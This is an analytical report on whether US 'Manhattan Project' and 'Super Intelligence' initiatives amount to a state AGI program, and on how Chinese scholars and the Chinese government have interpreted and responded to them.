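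The commission, Wright and Trump each used the phrase "Manhattan Project" for a different proposal. The commission wanted a program to develop AGI, Wright was talking about data centers and their electricity, and Trump was talking about faster science. Within a year the phrase had moved from an advisory report to a presidential order, but by then it no longer referred to AGI. An analyst who searched only for the phrase would mistake the three proposals for a single policy gaining strength.

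The department's officials also have their own reason to like the comparison, because the department descends from the Manhattan Project through the Atomic Energy Commission. They cite this history when they want to say that something is big.

A less well-known statement, the Department of Energy's undated web page *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, gives the office's mission as establishing a "Scientific Superintelligence (SSI) Lab" and also mentions the Manhattan Project. On paper, this looks more like a state AGI program than better-known statements do, because a government superintelligence laboratory is close to what a worried foreign ministry would expect to find.

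The plan is more modest than its name. The office wants to clean up and combine data from the national laboratories, train models in fields where the department has unusual data, and explore building a "self-driving" laboratory, in which machines run the experiments. Leading AI companies would share data and write papers with government scientists. The models would be open source, which would be odd in a secret race because anyone, including researchers in China, could download them.

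Much of this reappears in Genesis, and the lab may have been an early plan for it. It is unclear whether the department ever set up the lab or gave it a budget. The page lists a chief technology officer and three colleagues, and gives contact details for "The Office of Placeholder".

### A general's proposal

The most literal call for a second Manhattan Project came from a serving officer, Major General Jake Kwon, the director of strategic operations at Army headquarters. He and Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, wrote CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, apparently in late 2025. They argue that scientists supplied the ideas for the atomic bomb, but the Army made the work possible by building and guarding the secret cities and keeping spies out.

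They want the Army to do similar jobs for AI. Reserve and National Guard units could help build data centers and power plants for short periods. New security teams of counterintelligence agents, signals intelligence analysts, information warfare specialists, data scientists and cyber defenders would show companies how foreign states try to get into their facilities. The Army would also train soldiers to work in the AI industry and use AI agents in its planning, supply and targeting.

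Kwon and Jensen think AI now advances through better data, more chips and refinements to known designs, which takes a large network of firms more than a secluded group of scientists. They do not propose a new Los Alamos, and they expect much of the construction to be commercial. Their stated goal is American leadership in AI, not AGI.

The essay also says that the security teams would have to protect secrets while "managing adversary perceptions to avoid accelerating an AI arms race". Its title and its publication under a general's name may have made those perceptions harder to manage.

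A general's essay for a think tank is not an order and commits no money. The Army has since offered land for data centers, an idea the essay discusses favorably, but it did so on commercial terms. If the Army sent soldiers to build private data centers or put counterintelligence teams inside them, the proposal would be worth reconsidering as evidence of a state AGI program.

### "Super Intelligence" by order

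Trump tried out the new name for AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made it sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). On September 29 he signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

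This executive order had more legal force than the commission's report or the general's essay because it binds federal agencies, but it governs only the terms they use. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, and they "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks public promises, notes that agencies have no deadline for switching and need not change documents they have already issued. Old rules, contracts and grants also keep their wording.

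The order uses federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence to define Super Intelligence. The term therefore covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" toward goals that people have set, including spam filters and software that recommends films.

Trump made a larger claim in the order's opening passage, writing that frontier systems increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". Someone in Beijing might quote that line as evidence of what Washington thinks it is building. But the line sets no research goal, and the legal definition a few lines away is broad enough to include software as simple as a spam filter.

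Kratsios, the science adviser, had 60 days, until November 28, to draft legislation with a proper definition. It is not clear whether he met that deadline. On December 6, the Newsweek article *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the old statutory definition as the meaning of the new term. Even a finished draft would change nothing until Congress passed it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has guaranteed that from 2027 Congress won't use "SI" for AI in general.

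Giella found that most officials were complying, but unevenly. The State Department calls Pax Silica its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. Half of the 12 research projects in the Energy Department's October announcement have "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". Trump has called people who still use the term "the enemy", though on December 4 he said the technology "might be too super" at times.

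This confusion can mislead foreign analysts. The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* describes plans with private developers for "cutting-edge SI data centers and energy-generation projects on DOE lands". Anyone who spells out "SI" will read this as superintelligence data centers on land belonging to the department that maintains US nuclear warheads. Before September 29 that wording would have been alarming, but it now describes the leased sites at Paducah, Savannah River and elsewhere.

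The renaming also means that if an agency began work on AI far beyond human ability, it would probably announce it in the same words it now uses for a chatbot. Analysts can no longer learn much from whether the term appears, and have to read the budget and the contracts instead.

Stanciuc reports that the pages Trump posted also carried the signatures of six technology leaders, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Their signatures had no legal effect, because an executive order needs only the president's, even though they make the order look like a merger of state and industry. Trump also said that the companies had signed a voluntary accord under which they would more or less police themselves, which General Groves did not let his contractors do on the Manhattan Project. Vice President JD Vance, speaking the same day, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating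 them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the order, on October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies. To a foreign reader, the name sounds like a military unit or an espionage service. Translation into Chinese adds to the confusion, because the translator has to choose between *zhineng*, the intelligence of a mind, and *qingbao*, the kind that spies collect. The Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, used *qingbao* in its headline, which read something like "super intelligence-gathering troops", but used *zhineng* for the technology later in the article.

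The Force is a task force with 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Riley (2026) in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*. The report would therefore be due around the start of February 2027. It will also cover how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches, and recommendations will follow on how agencies could respond better with their existing powers. Under its charter, the group must plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" without overregulating the industry.

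Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Riley cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Vance will also serve, along with Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. The investor David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are to advise from outside. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

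The group is powerful but an odd choice for building AGI. None of those named comes from the Energy Department, which has the supercomputers, while the consumer protection and personnel agencies each supply a vice chair. Michael fits better because he oversees military research and could fund AI work, but he could already do that before the Force existed.

*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, describes the Force as a body that will coordinate federal policy and consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others. The story mentions no budget or plan to build anything. Giella credits the Force with new guidance on corporate compliance, but that guidance seems to have come from a Justice Department task force with a similar name.

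Clayton's remarks give a rival more reason for concern than the Force does. He told the *Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown so that developers could evaluate new models properly, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Clayton rejected the idea on television. The head of American intelligence therefore wants American companies to be first and opposes a slowdown even when several of their leaders ask for one, but a government can hold that policy preference without running an AGI program.

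### Slogans and commitments

| Statement | Speaker's authority | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| USCC: fund a program to acquire AGI (November 2024) | Advice to Congress | No such program by the end of 2025; a Pentagon study committee |
| Wright: the "next Manhattan Project" (July 2025) | Runs the laboratories and leases the land | Leasing deals with private developers |
| Trump: Genesis compared to the Manhattan Project (November 2025) | Executive order | Science awards, largely from existing budgets |
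| Energy Department office: a "Scientific Superintelligence" lab (undated) | Departmental plan | Unclear; similar work in Genesis |
| Kwon and Jensen: an Army role (about late 2025) | None; an essay | Army leases, on commercial terms |
| Trump: "Super Intelligence" (September 2026) | Executive order | New wording, unevenly used |
| Trump: the Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | Presidential task force | A report due about February 2027 |

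Only the first of these statements is a proposal for a state AGI program, and the people who made it had the least power to create one. When officials committed money or land, it was for commercial leases and scientific research.

Two years after the commission's report, neither the Genesis order nor the renaming order has supplied the multiyear AGI contracts or the DX rating that the commission asked for. Funding can follow a public call for a program, as it did after President Kennedy called for a moon landing in May 1961, when the United States had put one man into space for 15 minutes. But Kennedy asked Congress for specific sums, and Congress began to provide them within months.

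The Manhattan Project is also a poor guide to what officials would say publicly about a secret program. Groves rejected an early name, the Laboratory for the Development of Substitute Materials, because he thought it would make people curious. He followed the Army engineers' usual practice and named the project after the location of its first headquarters so that the name would not attract attention.

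## How do Chinese scholars and policy institutes read the program?

Chinese scholars disagree about what Washington is doing. Several describe a national mobilization like the Manhattan Project, others dismiss that comparison, and one prominent analyst thinks the United States is pursuing AGI mainly through its companies. They write about the Genesis Mission, the "Super Intelligence" orders and Stargate (a private venture to build data centers for OpenAI), but rarely mention the leased federal sites. No author discussed here appears to have called for preventive action such as sabotage or attack.

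### National mobilization

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai published the boldest reading on December 25, 2025, a month after Trump signed the Genesis order, and an English summary followed in January. In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) called Genesis a nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project, based on its "policy intensity and organizational scale". They think Washington wants to combine data, computing power, talent and institutions in one research system centered on AI.

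The team had some grounds for stressing data, since the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called scientific datasets a "national strategic asset", as Hendrix (2025) noted in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*. But nobody could have measured the scale of Genesis in December 2025, because the Energy Department had not yet published its 26 challenges or chosen its research projects. The team was mostly judging an order and the rhetoric around it.

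Members of the US administration had already made both comparisons, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*. The Fudan report shows that some people in China took the comparison seriously, but adds no evidence that it is right. Later spending counts against it, since the department's first-year awards came to about 2% of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money.

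By March 2026 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had the list of 26 Genesis challenges to work from. In *Analysis of Key Issues and AI Solutions for the 26 Challenges*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what practical need each challenge met, what made it hard and how AI might help. They concluded that the United States is using AI to reorganize research around national problems, drawing on its national laboratories, nuclear security system and supercomputers. They read Genesis as science policy and looked in it for lessons for China's own program of AI-assisted science.

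Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026), also of Fudan, make a much broader case in *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power"), a journal article covering events up to May 2026. They argue that Obama, Biden and Trump in his first term all treated AI as a technology for the government to promote and regulate, but that Trump in his second term treats it as power itself. In their account, leadership in AI is part of what makes the United States powerful, and pushing AI policy through lets Trump display personal authority.

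Cai and Wang call the way Washington organizes the effort "national mobilization." The federal government is trying to take AI regulation away from the states, the White House science office coordinates the work of other departments, and AI companies help carry out national strategy.

The part about regulation has little to do with building AGI, and it describes an ambition more than a result. By Cai and Wang's own figures, legislators in 45 states introduced 1,561 AI bills in the first three months of 2026, which looks more like disagreement over regulation than a coordinated effort.

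Their evidence on companies is better. Helberg came to government from the technology company Palantir, and Kratsios from Scale AI. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, to deploy their technology on its most secret networks. American forces used Anthropic's model Claude to gather intelligence and select targets in operations in Venezuela and the Middle East. When Anthropic objected in March 2026 to the use of its products for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from using its technology on relevant projects.

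Cai and Wang see this dispute as a sign that Trump cares more about power than safety. It also suggests that Washington was far from running Anthropic's research. The Pentagon could stop buying the company's models, as any customer could. Anthropic could also object to how the military used its models, whereas DuPont could never tell General Groves what the Army was allowed to do with DuPont's plutonium.

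Cai and Wang are less reliable on who pays. They write that the government and the companies invest jointly in Stargate and share the risks and returns. But in the previous sentence, they write that the companies put up the $500 billion. The government contributions they list may be valuable, but easier land approvals, secure energy, diplomatic support and favorable policy aren't joint investment.

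They also write that the administration has used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to secure computing power and decide who gets it first. Their example, an April 2026 presidential memorandum on energy infrastructure, relies on Section 303 of the act, which lets the government pay for more production capacity. The DX rating relies on a different part of the law, which lets the government move an order up a supplier's queue.

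Cai and Wang cite the earlier Fudan report for the idea that Genesis is a "national-level mobilization". Wang co-wrote that report, so the two works amount to one opinion about Genesis.

### Mei Yang and the Super Intelligence Force

After the renaming of AI and the creation of the Super Intelligence Force, those who read the program as mobilization could also cite these two steps. In October 2026 the commentator Mei Yang (2026) published *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* ("From 'artificial intelligence' to 'super intelligence'"), whose subtitle describes the United States as turning AI into a project of national strategic competition.

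Mei argues that American AI used to belong to companies, universities and investors, with the government in support. In Mei's account, it now depends on chips, electricity, factories and military buyers, all of which the state can influence, so Washington has begun to organize AI as a strategic project. Mei describes the relationship as a symbiosis of interests, in which the companies go along because a place in national strategy brings them resources, lighter regulation and steadier expectations.

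Symbiosis describes the leased sites quite well, although Mei does not discuss them. The government has land and wants computing power or investment, and the developers have money and want land. But each partner in a symbiosis has its own interests, whereas in a state program the government would have to be in charge.

Mei's account of the new name is harder to accept. Mei thinks the term "Super Intelligence" separates dangerous future systems from today's models, agents and data centers, which are still called "AI". In Mei's view, the government wants to speed up "AI" and can leave "Super Intelligence" to longer-term safety rules, so fear of the future systems would do less harm to today's industry.

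The order does not make the division Mei describes. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". One of Mei's own examples also counts against the division. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now calls data centers "Super Intelligence Factories", but under Mei's theory they should still be AI factories. Mei does note that the order keeps the old legal definition only for a transition period, so a narrower definition from Congress could still produce something like this division.

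Mei also compares the Super Intelligence Force to the bodies, often called leading groups, that China sets up to coordinate its ministries. A senior official takes charge, the group settles on a national task, and each ministry does its part. Mei sees the same pattern in the Force, which reports directly to the president, while the intelligence agencies watch foreign competitors, the Pentagon handles security uses and the trade regulator looks after competition in industry.

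The Force does resemble a leading group in its membership. But its main job is to write a report, while a leading group can keep ministries working on a task for years. Mei's case would be stronger if the Force continued after its report and started directing budgets.

### A poor comparison

In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li Yan (2025) argues that the Manhattan Project is the wrong model for AI. Li directs the institute for technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

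The wartime project was secret, had one clear goal and faced specific problems in physics and engineering that concentrated resources could solve. In Li's view, AI advances through constant improvements in data, algorithms and computing power, and no country can keep these improvements to itself. Li's main example is China, where models such as DeepSeek and Qwen improved even though the United States restricted the sale of advanced chips. An attempt to control the whole course of discovery from one national platform would therefore rest on a mistaken view of how innovation spreads.

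Li also expects practical difficulties. Genesis needs steady money for years, but Trump has cut research funding and will leave office. The program is meant to help solve energy problems, but its computers will draw on a strained grid long before any solutions arrive. Government departments, laboratories, universities and companies would have to share data and inventions that they have good reasons to keep to themselves. The first worry has the most support so far, since the administration's next budget request would again cut the Energy Department's Office of Science.

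Li calls the Manhattan Project label "little more than a political rallying point". Genesis itself still matters to Li as a major effort to secure American dominance in AI, aimed at China even though the order names no country. (Li also says that the order acknowledges American science is lagging behind China's, which is difficult to do without naming China.)

Li mostly discusses whether a Manhattan Project for AI would work. That doesn't settle whether Washington has started one, because many governments have started programs that were poorly suited to the technology.

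Zhang Zhipeng (2025) argues in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* that the federal government has less control over Genesis than it had over the Manhattan Project. Zhang writes that the government seized the land, hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents for the Manhattan Project, but under Genesis it has gone from "sovereign owner to a mere tenant".

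Zhang bases this on the text of the order. Section 3 directs the energy secretary to secure access to proprietary datasets, which the government would not need to do if it owned them. Section 5 calls for policies on who owns and sells the resulting inventions, a question that Groves settled in the government's favor. Zhang also counts six places where the order makes its instructions depend on available appropriations, and concludes that it is an unfunded mandate. Zhang thinks this is why the order directs the department to look for resources that industry partners could provide.

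Zhang's funding argument has held up, because most of the first year's money came from existing budgets. The rest goes too far. Zhang describes the US government as just another customer waiting in line for services it does not own, control or even understand. But the government owns 17 national laboratories, chooses the research projects and writes the rules on who gets the patents. "Customer" is about right for the general-purpose models in Genesis, though. The tenant comparison fits less well at Paducah or Fort Bliss, where the government is the landlord.

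### AGI as the goal, companies as the builders

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, is the Chinese analyst who writes most directly about AGI. Lu's essay appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a volume from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

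Lu calls the American approach a "model-centric path", which has AGI as its ultimate goal and concentrates resources on making models more capable. The government plans, funds basic research and regulates safety, while a handful of large companies do the technical work. Lu thinks this could bring quick breakthroughs but would leave the United States little room to adjust if the main technical route stalled.

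China, by contrast, is on what Lu calls a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state builds computing networks, opens up places to apply AI and spreads the technology through the economy. Lu notes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, which introduces a translated essay by Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports that many observers see a similar divide between the US and China and that Huang agrees with them.

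Of the Chinese readings, Lu's comes closest to the evidence from the leases and from Genesis, because it separates the aim from the builders. It is less clear about whose aim AGI is. AGI is certainly OpenAI's aim, but the Genesis order never mentions it. Lu dates the American groundwork for AGI to a 2016 report from the Obama White House. But that report put general AI at least decades away and advised that long-term worries about it should have little effect on current policy.

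Lu's essay also wrongly links Stargate to the January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure, saying the order "leveraged the Stargate Initiative as its cornerstone". The Chinese edition uses *zhuashou*, literally something to grip, which is officials' jargon for the tool that gets a job moving. Biden signed the order on January 14, but OpenAI and its partners didn't announce Stargate until January 21, at the Trump White House.

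That order, the founding document of the leasing program, was also the first to tell agencies to find federal land for data centers. Lu described it as part of Stargate, a private venture that had not yet been announced when the order was issued. An outsider can easily make this mistake, because the companies announced Stargate with a president beside them only a week after the order, and both involved very large data centers. Lu's description has since become slightly more accurate, because Stargate's backers SoftBank and OpenAI are now connected with the Portsmouth site.

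(Lu counts four executive orders in the package of July 2025 as well. Xiao (2025), in *Behind America’s New AI Policy*, correctly gives one action plan and three orders.)

Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang (2025), two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already described Stargate as much more of a state program in *美国“星际之门项目”对我国 AI发展带来的挑战与启示* ("Challenges and lessons of the US 'Stargate Project' for China's AI development"). They first say that Oracle, OpenAI and SoftBank are to fund the data centers, then treat the venture as a long-term American strategy to develop AGI. They say it comes with multiyear government contracts, the same priority as defense projects, a system for allocating and auditing the money, and limits on foreign investors' board seats.

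The companies announced none of these features, and Li and Yang cite no source for them. Several match proposals that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made to Congress two months before Stargate was announced. The commission wanted multiyear contracts and a DX rating for an AGI program, and it separately recommended keeping China-based investors off the boards of American companies in strategic technologies. Li and Yang seem to have attached these proposals, which Congress had not adopted, to a private construction plan that was going ahead, making it look like a state AGI program.

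They even describe it with a Chinese slogan, "concentrating forces to accomplish big things", which officials in Beijing use to praise their own system. Mei's comparison with leading groups also draws on China's system. Analysts who work in a country where the state normally directs large technology projects may be quick to conclude that Washington is directing a project when it is only encouraging it. Americans can make the opposite mistake about China, and the commission's claim that Beijing was racing toward AGI may have been an example.

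### An economic criticism of "Super Intelligence"

The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao argued in the journal *Cultural Aspect* that the renaming would not solve three economic problems, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

- Companies have spent enormous sums on AI, but the gains in productivity have mostly stayed with data center operators and software developers.
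- Much skilled work depends on knowledge that people cannot put into words, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed. Jiang thinks current models can handle only explicit, repetitive tasks such as editing documents and summarizing meetings, and so can't take over complex work in factories.
- A few companies control the money and the computers, so they steer research toward replacing and monitoring workers when it could be helping them.

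The second point was out of date when Jiang made it. Cai and Wang describe an Anthropic model, released six months earlier, that needed only simple guidance to find software flaws and chain them into a complete attack. That is much more advanced than summarizing meetings, though still far from running a factory.

Jiang worries that technology giants shape government policy through their computing power, donations and defense contracts, which conflicts with the mobilization reading. Cai and Wang worry instead that Trump is bending the companies to the state's purposes. Both could be partly right. But a rival state that believed Jiang would see an overpriced industry with too much influence in Washington, and would have little reason to fear a weapons program.

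### The leased sites and the advice to Beijing

None of the longer works discussed here examines Portsmouth, Paducah, Fort Bliss or any other leased site. Cai and Wang come closest. They summarize Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits and mention that it encourages building on polluted industrial land, but they don't discuss Energy Department or military leases. The Chinese financial press did cover the Army's plans. Li Jia's article for Wallstreetcn described them as a trade of land for computing power, a commercial reading that is accurate on the published terms.

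These works also don't mention MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), the claim that great powers will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance and so deter such bids. But this is only a handful of works, and other Chinese writers may well have discussed both subjects.

What the authors recommend is mostly investment at home and diplomacy abroad:

| Source | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Cai and Wang | Keep building independent technology; help lead global AI governance; work with developing countries on technology and standards |
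| Li Shushu and Yang | Spend more on core research; pool the efforts of government, companies and universities; recruit talent from abroad |
| Xiao and colleagues | Hold expert talks on AI risks; set up channels for reporting serious incidents; discuss safety testing together |
| ChinaTechNews, on Jiang | Support open models, public computing and tools designed around workers |

Lu gave similar advice in an earlier article with a Tongji colleague, *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("A new stage in the US-China AI contest under Trump 2.0"; Lu and Cai, 2025). They see national security at the center of American AI policy but still want the two countries to limit their rivalry in basic research, study risks together and concentrate on crisis management in security matters. In a note to Mei's article, the editor also expects competition and cooperation to continue side by side, with the advantage going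 to whichever country first turns its strength in AI into national power.

The most combative advice comes from Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing. In *China's AI Strategy*, he wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. This is a plan to win customers, which would hurt American companies if it worked but would not stop the United States from building anything.

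Li Shushu and Yang discuss espionage only as a threat to China. They warn that the United States could use AI-driven cyberattacks to steal Chinese training data and technical documents, and they recommend better security. They also recommend copying the American effort as they understand it. They are therefore arguing for a bigger state effort in China based on a mistaken account of a private venture. If the American program is misread, this kind of response is a more immediate danger than an attack on a data center.

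One contributor to the Tsinghua volume, Qi Haotian of Peking University, does write about pressure to strike first. Qi points out that AI could help a stronger country find and destroy a weaker one's nuclear forces. If the weaker country came to doubt that its weapons would survive, it could feel that it had to use them before they were destroyed. This pressure comes from AI that hunts for missiles, wherever that AI was trained. Qi's remedies include pledges not to use nuclear weapons first.

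Qi also proposes a narrow hotline for AI incidents, which the two governments would use to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, local, disguised or still spreading. They would exchange a short form giving the time of the event, the sectors affected, how confident they were about the cause, any signs of disguise and the steps taken to contain it. They would not try to settle blame during the event.

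Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua center's deputy director, explains in the same volume why this might help. As AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, a government may find it harder to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack. If a large American training run failed for no obvious reason, the US government might suspect China even if China had done nothing.

### How much weight to give these sources

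Several of these authors work close to the government. Li Yan's institute has ties to the intelligence ministry. China's science ministry commissioned the project behind Li Shushu and Yang's article. The Tsinghua center says in the Chinese edition of its volume that it does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries. It has also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019. Such ties make officials more likely to hear an author's views, but they also give the author a reason to stay near the official line, and the articles are still not government policy.

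Audience may matter even more. The main accounts of an American state mobilization first appeared in Chinese: the Fudan report, Cai and Wang's article, Mei's commentary and Li and Yang's study of Stargate. The two writers who reject the Manhattan Project comparison outright did so in English-language outlets. Li Yan wrote for China-US Focus, a website run by a Hong Kong foundation that promotes relations between the two countries, and Zhang wrote for the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper.

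With so few works, this pattern could be chance, but both groups had an incentive to write as they did. Authors who want Beijing to spend more on AI gain from describing a formidable American effort, while those addressing Americans may prefer to sound confident and play down any threat. Jiang is a partial exception, having been just as dismissive in Chinese about the renaming.

The Tsinghua volume exists in both languages, and Lu makes essentially the same argument in each, including the mistake about Stargate, so there is no sign of one message for foreigners and another for Chinese readers. Tone does vary by outlet. The Chinese news site Guancha opened its August 2026 interview with Cai by describing how American alarm over Chinese models was turning into "something close to panic" (Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026)). Cai's journal article is much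 drier than the interview.

The lack of public calls by Chinese scholars for preventive action against American data centers is only slightly reassuring. A Chinese scholar could hardly publish a proposal to sabotage the centers, since it would contradict Beijing's public support for dialogue and embarrass the government abroad. The published record would therefore look much the same even if a few experts recommended sabotage in private.

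Chinese experts also write restricted reports for officials, which foreigners rarely see. Some official advice does occasionally become public. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) contains the text of a lecture on AI that the computer scientist Tan Tieniu gave in 2018 to the Standing Committee of China's legislature. But a lecture to a large committee is about the least secret advice a government gets, so it is a poor guide to what the intelligence ministry or the army asks its own experts.

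For this reason, the papers' factual claims may be more useful than their recommendations. Censors had no reason to suppress Li and Yang's belief that Stargate came with government contracts and defense-level priority. They published it as part of a project that the science ministry funded, so some Chinese officials may well have believed it too.

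## How have China's government and other states responded?

On September 26, 2026, the day after Xi Jinping ended a state visit to the United States, China's foreign ministry took questions about why the White House account of the visit said "super intelligence" where the Chinese account said "artificial intelligence". A spokesperson replied that China attached importance to the American position and respected the choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Chinese officials have been much angrier about American sanctions, cyber operations and the use of AI in war. Public comment from them on the Genesis Mission is hard to find.

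### What Beijing "respects"

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet on the visit said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's reply mentions no such agreement. In the original wording, the ministry says it respects the American *tifa*, or formulation (Hong Kong China News Agency, 2026). Communist Party officials choose their formulations with great care, and a government can respect another's formulation without adopting it. American diplomats did something similar in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, when they "acknowledged" the Chinese position on Taiwan without endorsing it.

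The reply suggests that the ministry took "super intelligence" as a brand name. A polite remark about terminology would have been a strange answer if the ministry thought the White House was literally announcing that the two presidents had agreed to discuss machines beyond human ability. But the ministry was also speaking at the end of a friendly state visit and had good reason to avoid a quarrel. Trump ordered American agencies to use the term three days later.

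It is unclear whether China's foreign ministry, its defense ministry or its military newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, has commented on Genesis or on the data centers planned for Fort Bliss and other bases. Silence would not prove a lack of interest, since armed forces seldom publish what they think of a rival's installations.

### What Chinese officials object to

China's defense ministry made the official statement that comes closest to expressing fear of a decisive American lead. On March 11, 2026, a reporter asked its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, about the Pentagon's reported demand that AI companies allow unrestricted military use of their technology, and about the American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang objected to letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, and opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy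 must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026).

Jiang was talking about AI that American forces were already using, and never mentioned AGI. Jiang proposed international rules under the United Nations as a remedy. A strategist who expects China to fear American AGI could still quote Jiang's phrase, because a state that expects its rival to gain absolute dominance has a motive to act early.

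China does not want to ban military AI either. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

Chinese officials also object to what Washington does, or might do, to China. In March the foreign ministry responded to reports that the Pentagon was talking to leading companies about AI tools that would search China's power grids and other sensitive networks for flaws American forces could exploit in a conflict. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. If the reports were right, the Pentagon was preparing for attacks on Chinese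 infrastructure similar to those American strategists worry China might carry out on American infrastructure.

In April the ministry called American accusations that China had taken intellectual property from AI laboratories "utterly groundless", Xinhua reported in *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry later objected to threatened sanctions over "distillation", training one model on the answers of another. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, it accused Washington of turning technology and trade into political tools.

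These complaints come from a government that expects to compete and resents the obstacles. Xi expressed the same grievance more diplomatically in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, saying that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). His remark fits an objection to American dominance, whether companies or the state bring it about.

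Chinese officials have also expressed fear of AI itself. As early as 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. MIRI was looking for encouraging quotations, and a collection like this cannot show how often Chinese officials talk that way or how much their fear affects what they fund.

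### The dialogue on AI

Trump and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the introduction to the Tsinghua volume by Xiao and colleagues. The Biden administration had already held a single round of talks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

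China and the United States held the first session of their new AI dialogue in September, during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations and shortly before Xi's visit, a commerce ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US side. During the visit, the presidents agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

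The two governments have described the arrangement differently:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |
| Expected work | Testing models before release; keeping humans in charge of important decisions | No specific areas listed |

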